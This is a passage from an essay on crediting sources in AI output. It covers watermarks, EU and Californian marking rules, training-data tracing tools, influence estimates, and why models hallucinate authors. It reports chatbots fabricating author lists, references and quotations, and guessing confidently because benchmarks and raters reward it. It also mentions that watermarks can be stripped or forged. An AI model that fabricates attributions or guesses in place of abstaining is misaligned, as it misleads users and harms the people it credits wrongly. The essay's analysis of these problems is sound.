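A watermark decoder needs a threshold for how strong a signal must be before it reports a watermark. Gowal and colleagues compared systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners had the best picture quality and robustness. At that rate, a platform that scanned ten million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. As with reference checkers, a small error rate can lead to many false accusations, in this case against artists who drew their pictures by hand.

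Gowal and colleagues think no watermark can be perfectly secure. An attacker may try to remove one, or to forge one so that a real photograph appears to be AI-generated.

Each company's checker also covers only certain files. OpenAI's searches images and audio for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks, but it detects only files made with OpenAI's tools. If it finds nothing, the file may still come from another company's generator.

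### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google's SynthID-Text that the company is adding to future Claude models. When several next words would work equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the key.

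In a simplified version, the key gives each possible next word a 0 or a 1, and the model tends to pick a word with a 1 when it has a free choice. The numbers change with the preceding words, so no word becomes more common overall. In unmarked text, about half the words would have a 1 by chance. The probability that at least 130 out of 200 free choices would have a 1 by chance is less than 1 in 50,000. For at least 13 out of 20, the same proportion, it is about 13%.

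A text watermark is least reliable on short passages, including most quotations. It is also sparse in code and factual writing, where a different word would often be wrong. Some of it probably survives light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it. CREATe, a copyright research centre, notes that a developer has already released a tool that he says can remove Claude's watermark.

Detecting the watermark doesn't establish authorship. Anthropic says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude translates a novel, the whole translation will carry the watermark because Claude chose every word, but the novelist still wrote the book.

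### What European and Californian law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026, when the grace period added to the Act by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ended.

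The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists the main exceptions, including source code and help with standard editing, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People who use AI professionally must also visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed or taken editorial responsibility for.

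Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's methods include signed, time-stamped metadata and watermarks that people can't perceive, according to the law firm PLMJ. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed the code by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

California's rules also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis's *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes them as covering images, video and audio. Companies had to put a hidden disclosure in generated files, let users add a visible one, and provide a public detection tool. The rules originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users.

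The rules changed within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 1000, took effect when it was enacted on 30 September. The law removed the million-user threshold, so the rules now cover smaller companies whose generators are publicly accessible in California. It also rewrote the duties on detection and provenance, so many earlier summaries are out of date.

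From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California may not knowingly strip certain provenance data or digital signatures from content where keeping them is technically feasible (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*). This rule could do more for Content Credentials than further voluntary commitments, although it may not cover platforms that lose records by accident. New duties for cameras and similar devices begin in 2028, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), which Senator Josh Becker's office wrote before SB 1000 passed.

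These marking duties concern AI's part in making a file. They don't require a company to credit the illustrators or writers whose work its model learned from. The European duty doesn't cover a copied function such as Anna Lind's `frost_risk`, because it is source code.

### Finding matching text in the training data

The most direct way to look for a model's sources is to search its training data for the words it produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The data for the largest model covered contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

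Reading through all of the text for each answer would take far too long, so the researchers built an index. It lists every starting position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A program can find a phrase in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it has to search, which takes just over 40 comparisons for 4.6 trillion entries.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. It scores each stretch by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the data score one in a million, while three that each make up 0.01% score one in a trillion. The tool keeps the most distinctive stretches, which are those with the lowest scores, and this leaves about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens.

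OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch of text. It merges overlapping results and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and the answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. In the final version, GPT-4o's relevance ratings averaged 1.82 out of 3 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five. These ratings measure whether a document is on the same topic and don't show whether the model learned from it.

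If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random, so it may leave out the original. In one of the researchers' examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure". The document shown was a piece of hobbit fan fiction, whose author may well have borrowed the line too.

OLMoTrace can also match common phrases to irrelevant documents. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked a newer OLMo model for a conference biography of himself. It wrongly described him as a co-founder of co:here and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace returned documents that shared stock phrases with the answer, including one about a different software engineer, but none of those he saw related to him or explained where the false claims came from.

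Small changes in wording also make sources harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. The tool did well on stretches of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Code-matching filters have the same problem.

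Such a search works on any model if the operator has the training data, so when that data is secret, only the developer could run one.

### Estimating a document's influence

Another approach is to ask how the model's answer would change if a particular document were missing from the training data. Suppose a toy model has learned from five documents who devised a frost formula. Three name Lind and two name Berg. The model's probability of answering "Lind" is the share of documents that name her, 3/5 or 60%.

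Without one of the Lind documents, the probability would be 2/4, or 50%. That document's influence on the answer is therefore 10 percentage points. Without one of the Berg documents, the probability would rise to 3/4, or 75%, so that document's influence is −15 points.

For OLMo, measuring this exactly would mean training the model again 3.2 billion times, leaving out a different document each time. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. The standard formula for the change in an answer *f* after removing one of *n* documents is:

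Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*

Here ∇*L* describes how the document pulls on the model's parameters. *H*⁻¹ converts the removal of that pull into a change in the parameters, accounting for how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. ∇*f* describes how much the answer changes when the parameters change.

The toy model has a single parameter, the 60%. With a least-squares fit, *H* and ∇*f* are both 1, and ∇*L* is the model's prediction minus the document's answer, where Lind counts as 1 and Berg as 0.

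| Document removed | Estimated change | Estimated probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that names Lind | (0.6 − 1)/5 = −0.08 | 52% | 50% |
| One that names Berg | (0.6 − 0)/5 = +0.12 | 72% | 75% |

The estimates have the right direction and roughly the right size. In this toy model, they would get closer with more documents, but they are much less reliable for a large neural network. The formula assumes that training has reached the best fit to the data, but language models usually aren't trained to that point.

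Influence functions are also hard to compute. *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 32 billion parameters it would have about 10²¹ entries. Researchers use approximations, but Liu and colleagues still judged the method intractable for training data with trillions of tokens.

The accuracy of a tracing method is hard to check because measuring a work's true influence requires retraining the model without it. *TRAK* (2023) uses a substitute test called FTRACE-TREX. Researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts and find the facts that it gets right only afterwards. A tracing method scores well if it finds the abstracts that express those facts. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't quite measure influence. An abstract could push the model towards the right answer without stating the fact, and the benchmark would count a method's choice of that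 abstract as a mistake.

### Why a match and a cause can come apart

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's answer or as citations for it. The model may have learned a matching sentence from another copy or put it together from common phrases, so removing the document the tool found might not change the answer.

A document can also strongly influence an answer without sharing any distinctive wording with it. GPT-5 could have learned an argument from Noga Alon's proof and later written it out in other words. A model can learn about a book from its translation. One research proposal renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", so a search for the new name would not have found the old method.

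Influence estimates can in principle catch such cases, but they underestimate the influence of repeated material. If all five documents in the toy example named Lind, the model would answer "Lind" with 100% probability, and removing any one of them would not change that. Each document would have zero influence, although the model would give that answer only because of the five together. Removing all the copies as a group would show their combined influence, but this requires finding them first.

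Even a correct influence estimate doesn't settle who deserves credit. A model could have learned Lind's formula from a web page that copied it without her name, and not from her own page. A correct estimate would then trace the formula to the copy, even though Lind is its author.

### Paying creators by estimated contribution

If influence could be measured well, an AI company could use it to share income with creators. Suppose it sets aside €1,000 for two illustrators whose work has estimated influences of 8 and 2 on a set of pictures. They would receive €800 and €200. If the second estimate should have been 4, the fair split would have been about €667 and €333. The error would have cost the second illustrator about €133, and neither illustrator could have detected it.

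Such a scheme would also need rules for copies. If it paid for every influential file, someone could earn money by uploading other people's drawings before training began. If it measured each copy's influence separately, an illustrator whose work appears all over the web might receive almost nothing, as would happen with the five identical documents.

A fixed licence fee agreed before training avoids these problems, although it ignores how useful each work turns out to be. Contribution-based payment is easier to defend for search assistants, because it could start from a log of the pages they retrieved rather than an estimate of each work's contribution. For trained models, these estimates are too uncertain to be the only basis for someone's income.

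### Which errors the tools can detect

| Error | Content Credentials | Watermark | Exact matching | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong authors on a real work | If the real creator signed it | No | Sometimes, if a matching document has a byline | No |
| Invented work under a real name | Can reveal that AI made the file | Can reveal that AI made the file | No | No |
| Invented words under a real name | No | Rarely, because most quotations are short | No | No |
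| Real source cited for what it does not say | No | No | No | No |
| Uncredited reuse | If the record lists the source files | No | Yes, if the wording is unchanged | Can suggest sources to check |
| Existing result presented as new | No | No | Rarely | Can suggest sources to check |

Exact matching can't show that a quotation was invented, because the training data doesn't include everything a person has said. A reference checker is far more useful than any of these tools for finding a false reference in a bibliography. Someone still has to read a real source to find out whether it supports a claim.

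## What honest attribution would require of a model

Reference checkers, watermarks and tracing tools help only after a model has produced something. Many of the errors they are meant to catch would not arise if the model gave credit more carefully. A model can't owe an author credit as a scholar does, because nobody can hold it accountable. A "duty" here therefore means a standard that developers can train a model to meet and then test it against.

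An attribution names an author and implies that there is good reason to believe the name is correct. A model that guesses the right author still misleads readers into thinking it had such a reason, and guessing may produce the wrong author for the next paper.

### Seven duties

1. Name an author only with adequate grounds. Memory is good enough for the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, but not for a paper with five citations. A model may also have grounds for only part of an answer. If it can recall only the first author of "Attention Is All You Need", it should write "Vaswani et al." and stop.
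2. Say whether the answer comes from a document or from memory. This has to apply to each detail, because a model can find the right paper through a search and still fill in the coauthors from memory.
3. Copy the bibliographic record instead of completing it. If the record has no issue number, the reference should have none either.
4. Keep quotation separate from paraphrase. Quotation marks should enclose only words that the model can copy from a source it has been given or has retrieved. When it edits a draft, it should leave existing quotations alone.
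5. Keep licence notices. A model that reproduces Anna Lind's `frost_risk` should reproduce her copyright notice and licence too.
6. Search before calling a result new. A model can commit "subconscious plagiarism", so the lack of any obvious source proves little. "I searched these two databases and found no earlier proof" is an honest report, while "this is a new result" usually claims too much.
7. Never put invented words under a real name. This covers endorsements, advice and signatures as well as quotations.

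The first duty requires stronger grounds when an error could do more harm. Wrongly attributing an offensive essay to someone could get them fired, while a wrong name in a pub quiz hardly matters.

The seventh duty leaves much less room for judgement, because the system either took the words from a source or generated them. Quotations from memory are harder, because a model may recall a famous line perfectly or recall only the idea and rebuild the sentence around it. It should therefore look the words up or drop the quotation marks. Fiction and parody are reasonable exceptions if the text itself makes clear that the words are invented. A warning elsewhere in the chat is not enough, because it is lost when someone copies the passage.

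Ordinary software can enforce some of these duties. When a user asks for five quotes from a transcript, a program can search the transcript for each quote the model returns and reject any it doesn't find. That would have stopped the invented quotes that Steven Rosenbaum says ChatGPT gave him. The first duty is harder, because it requires a model to decline when its memory is poor, and much of its training can push it to answer anyway.

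### Why training produces guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot credited him with a different dissertation that he had not written, and none gave the right year.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors by language models to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so it has to learn each one separately. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the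 text leaves out.

A paper's title gives little indication of who wrote it. The subject and the usual collaborators narrow the possibilities, but these clues also make a wrong author list more convincing.

Kalai and colleagues derive the prediction from a more general result. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and the model classifies them using its own probabilities. The share of errors in what the model writes will then be at least about twice the share of statements it misclassifies. If it can't separate the two at all, it misclassifies half of them, and nearly everything it writes on the subject will be wrong. A model may write many more errors than this minimum, since GPT-4o recalled author lists far less well than it recognised them.

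The second stage turns the model into an assistant and should teach it to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of naming the right author therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

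People's preferences can have a similar effect. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. To a rater who doesn't look it up, a complete reference with four authors, a volume and page numbers looks better than one that stops at "et al.", even if those details are wrong.

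Search doesn't remove the incentive. A model that searches and finds nothing useful still gains from guessing if the test doesn't penalise wrong answers.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could easily avoid hallucination by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know". The two points are compatible because a system can avoid a false answer without knowing the true one. Honest attribution requires a model only to avoid false answers, not to name the author of every work.

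There is also evidence that models have useful information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites research by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being correct, for example, about 70% of them are. However, a model asked who wrote something rarely has a list of names to choose from. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and less so afterwards.

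### When should a model answer?

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. They call this threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the best score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

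At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The researchers list the penalty as 2 in their examples, which doesn't match their formula.) If a model has 60% confidence in who wrote a paper, its expected score for naming the author is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

The right threshold depends on the use. Someone trying to remember a novelist's name may want the model's best guess, so a threshold of 0.5, with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, would suit them. A reference for publication needs a threshold of at least 0.9, and the penalty at 0.9 is 9 points.

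Stating the threshold in the question lets one model serve both users. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one will each do well on some tests and badly on others. A stated threshold also lets testers check whether a model's behaviour changes as it should, by comparing its right and wrong answers at several values of *t*.

The rule treats an answer as either right or wrong, which works better for a birthday than for a list of eight authors. A fairer test would score each name separately. A model could then earn points for naming Vaswani, leave out the names it can't recall, and lose points only for naming people who didn't write the paper.

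### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, rather than how often its answers are false. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

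In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

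The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and is the same as a threshold of 0.5. The table adds a threshold of 0.75 to show how much the choice of penalty matters. The numbers are per 100 questions, and some are approximate because they were calculated from the published rates and scores.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
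|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 4 | 54 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 48 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68 | 22 | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, so it would rank first on a test that ignores errors, but it ranks last when the penalty is 3 points per error. With a 9-point penalty, Argon would overtake Carbon. But the models were not told about the higher penalties, and might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

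Carbon gives ten more right answers than Argon and about two more wrong ones, which most users would accept, so its higher rate doesn't necessarily make it worse. Fable 5.1 gives ten more right answers than Carbon but about 18 more wrong ones.

Developers can change this behaviour. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But the rise from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the next release can undo some of the improvement.

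The firm's main index of model intelligence now includes a penalty for guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. Even with the larger weight on accuracy, the index often doesn't favour guessing. For the model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 declined, one more right answer would add about 0.04 points to the index, and one more wrong answer would subtract about 0.13. Answering would therefore raise its expected score only if the answer had more than about a 78% chance of being right. For a model like Argon, which seldom guesses, the threshold would be about 50%.

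The questions cover facts in general, so these rates don't show how often the same models would invent an author. Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to give biomedical references but still fabricated some. Topaz and colleagues suggest that methods for estimating a model's uncertainty could make it decline more consistently.

### Asking the same question again

One such method, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to ask who wrote a paper several times and compare the answers. The names should stay the same if the model has learned them, but vary if it is inventing them, since it then has many plausible names to choose from. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and received three different wrong dates. They also cite research by Agrawal and colleagues on whether models can detect when they are hallucinating references.

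Suppose a model recommends the invented paper "Recurrence-Free Translation with Deep Attention", and the user asks who wrote it in three new chats. The answers might be:

- Vaswani, Shazeer and Gomez
- Vaswani, Parmar and Kaiser
- Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio

The first two lists share one name out of five, an overlap of 0.2, and the third shares none with either. The average overlap is about 0.07. For "Attention Is All You Need", a good model should give nearly the same eight names each time, with an overlap close to 1.

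The chats must be separate, because a model may repeat an answer it gave earlier in the same chat. If the system is set to always pick the most likely next word, it may give the same invented list even in separate chats.

Some errors also recur from one answer to the next. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, invented papers by "Green, M. L., & Brown, T. J." in one subject after another. A model may have learned a false attribution from its training data, or may always confuse an obscure paper with the same famous one. Its answers then agree because they repeat the same error. Asking a different model helps only if that model didn't learn the same mistake.

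The check can also make a real but obscure paper look invented. A model may have seen the paper's title but be unable to recall its authors, so the names it gives vary. Varying names are therefore a good reason to distrust the author list, but weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

Comparing whole author lists from repeated answers can hide a partly right answer. If Vaswani appears in every answer but the coauthors keep changing, the first author is probably right and the others are probably guesses. A careful system would keep the name that recurs and look up the rest.

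Looking up the paper is usually better than asking the model about it repeatedly. Asking five times about each of 40 references takes 200 queries, while searching a bibliographic database takes 40 and returns the actual record. Repeated questions are most useful when no database covers the work, or when a developer wants an easy way to decide when a model should search.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

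OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models behind its products should behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, does the same for Claude.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both call for honesty about uncertainty. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the constitution, Claude should be calibrated and admit when it doesn't know something. A model that followed either document would not fill in a partly remembered author list with likely names.

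The OpenAI ranking orders the outcomes the same way as the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, but it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Without that number, the ranking can't determine whether a model should answer at 60% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% suggests that it still guesses too often after OpenAI's training, though some guesses are compatible with the ranking.

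The Model Spec asks models to cite sources where appropriate, while the constitution relies more on its general principles of honesty. Both also tell models to respect creators' rights. But a model can respect copyright by rewording someone's argument and still not say whose it was. Neither general honesty nor respect for copyright settles when an idea needs credit, so developers would do well to specify this.

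The constitution also separates sincere statements from performative ones, such as a persuasive essay or a story that a user has asked for. This distinction is sensible, because a model isn't lying when it writes dialogue for a villain in a novel. But a user may publish a persuasive essay that the model wrote, and readers will take any quotation in it as genuine. The seventh duty should therefore apply to essays, articles and speeches even when the model is writing on someone else's behalf.

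### Most knowledge has no single source

One objection to these duties is that much of what a model has learned has no single source. Thousands of pages explain that water expands when it freezes, and naming one of them would be arbitrary. The same is true of a news event that a dozen outlets covered.

Honest attribution doesn't require a reference after every sentence. People already leave common knowledge uncited and credit the author of a particular finding, argument or phrase. A practical test is whether a specialist would associate the point with particular people. The claim that attention lets a network weigh different parts of a text needs no citation, but an account of how attention was introduced to translation should name Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio.

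Some cases will still be doubtful, such as an argument that several people developed over many years. "Several researchers have argued this, and I don't know who was first" is an honest answer. It is better than crediting the most famous of them, because someone can add the right name later without first having to notice and withdraw a wrong one.

### Full credit would make answers unusable

Even if a tool could trace every influence on an answer, few people would want to read the result. A tool such as OLMoTrace could return some 200 documents for an answer of a few paragraphs, and many of them would be irrelevant or repeat what others had written.

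A model should credit fewer sources and choose them more carefully. It should name the sources it retrieved and relied on, any author it quotes or closely follows, and the earliest source it can find for a distinctive idea. For most answers, this list is short. Details such as the full author list can go behind a link, as long as the link leads to the right record.

This leaves out the many writers who improved a model's general ability without contributing anything identifiable to a particular answer. They may have a fair claim to payment, or to a say in whether a company uses their work. But a list of millions of names under every answer would give none of them meaningful credit, so licences and public records of training data are better ways to address that claim.

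### Would abstention hide lesser-known authors?

The most serious objection is that when a model declines to name authors it is unsure of, obscure authors lose the most. Zhong and colleagues found that models recall who wrote famous papers far better than who wrote obscure ones, so a model that names authors only when it is confident will mostly name famous people. Users may then read and cite those famous authors, whose names will appear even more often in the next model's training data.

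Guessing would hardly help. If nearly all the names a model gives for little-cited papers are wrong, the real authors get almost no credit from its answers, and other people get credit they haven't earned. If the model declines to name an author, the user at least knows there is a name to find.

Looking the paper up is better than either. When a model can't recall who wrote a work, it should search for the record. If it has no search tool, it should give the title and say that it doesn't know who wrote it. A database can also supply possible records for the model to choose from, because a model can recognise authors it can't recall, but the choice still needs checking against the title.

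The objection is harder to answer when a user asks for a reading list. The model then selects which works to mention, and a cautious model will tend to recommend the works it can recall best. Even if every reference is correct, the list may leave out good recent work by lesser-known people. Developers can reduce this by having the model search by subject before it recommends anything. They should also report accuracy and abstention separately for famous and obscure works, because a good average can hide a model that credits only the famous ones.

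### Who should do what?

It makes sense to give each task to whoever has the information and means to do it. The model controls the wording of an answer, so it can stop after the names it knows, leave out quotation marks and say that it hasn't searched. It can't reliably report where it learned something, and it may be wrong about whether it looked up a detail.

The developer can solve part of that problem by labeling answers from its software's record of which pages the model retrieved, instead of relying on the model's description. Developers can also copy bibliographic records directly, check quotations against their sources, match code against public projects, and penalize wrong answers in training. Users can do few of these things for themselves.

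Companies that build products on someone else's model have duties too. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding between instructions from OpenAI, these companies and users. This ranking suits many choices about credit. A company may reasonably ask for short answers with links instead of full references, and a user may ask for no footnotes. But neither can consent on behalf of the person whose name appears in the answer. A writing assistant told to present its own advice as Julia Angwin's should refuse, whoever gave the instruction.

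The user decides what to publish, and readers and the people named in a text can reasonably hold the user responsible for it. This responsibility includes opening each source, checking the author list and the exact words of quotations, and noting which ideas came from the model. A developer can make this work much quicker by showing where each detail came from, but it should not use the user's duty to check as an excuse for presenting guesses and records in the same way.
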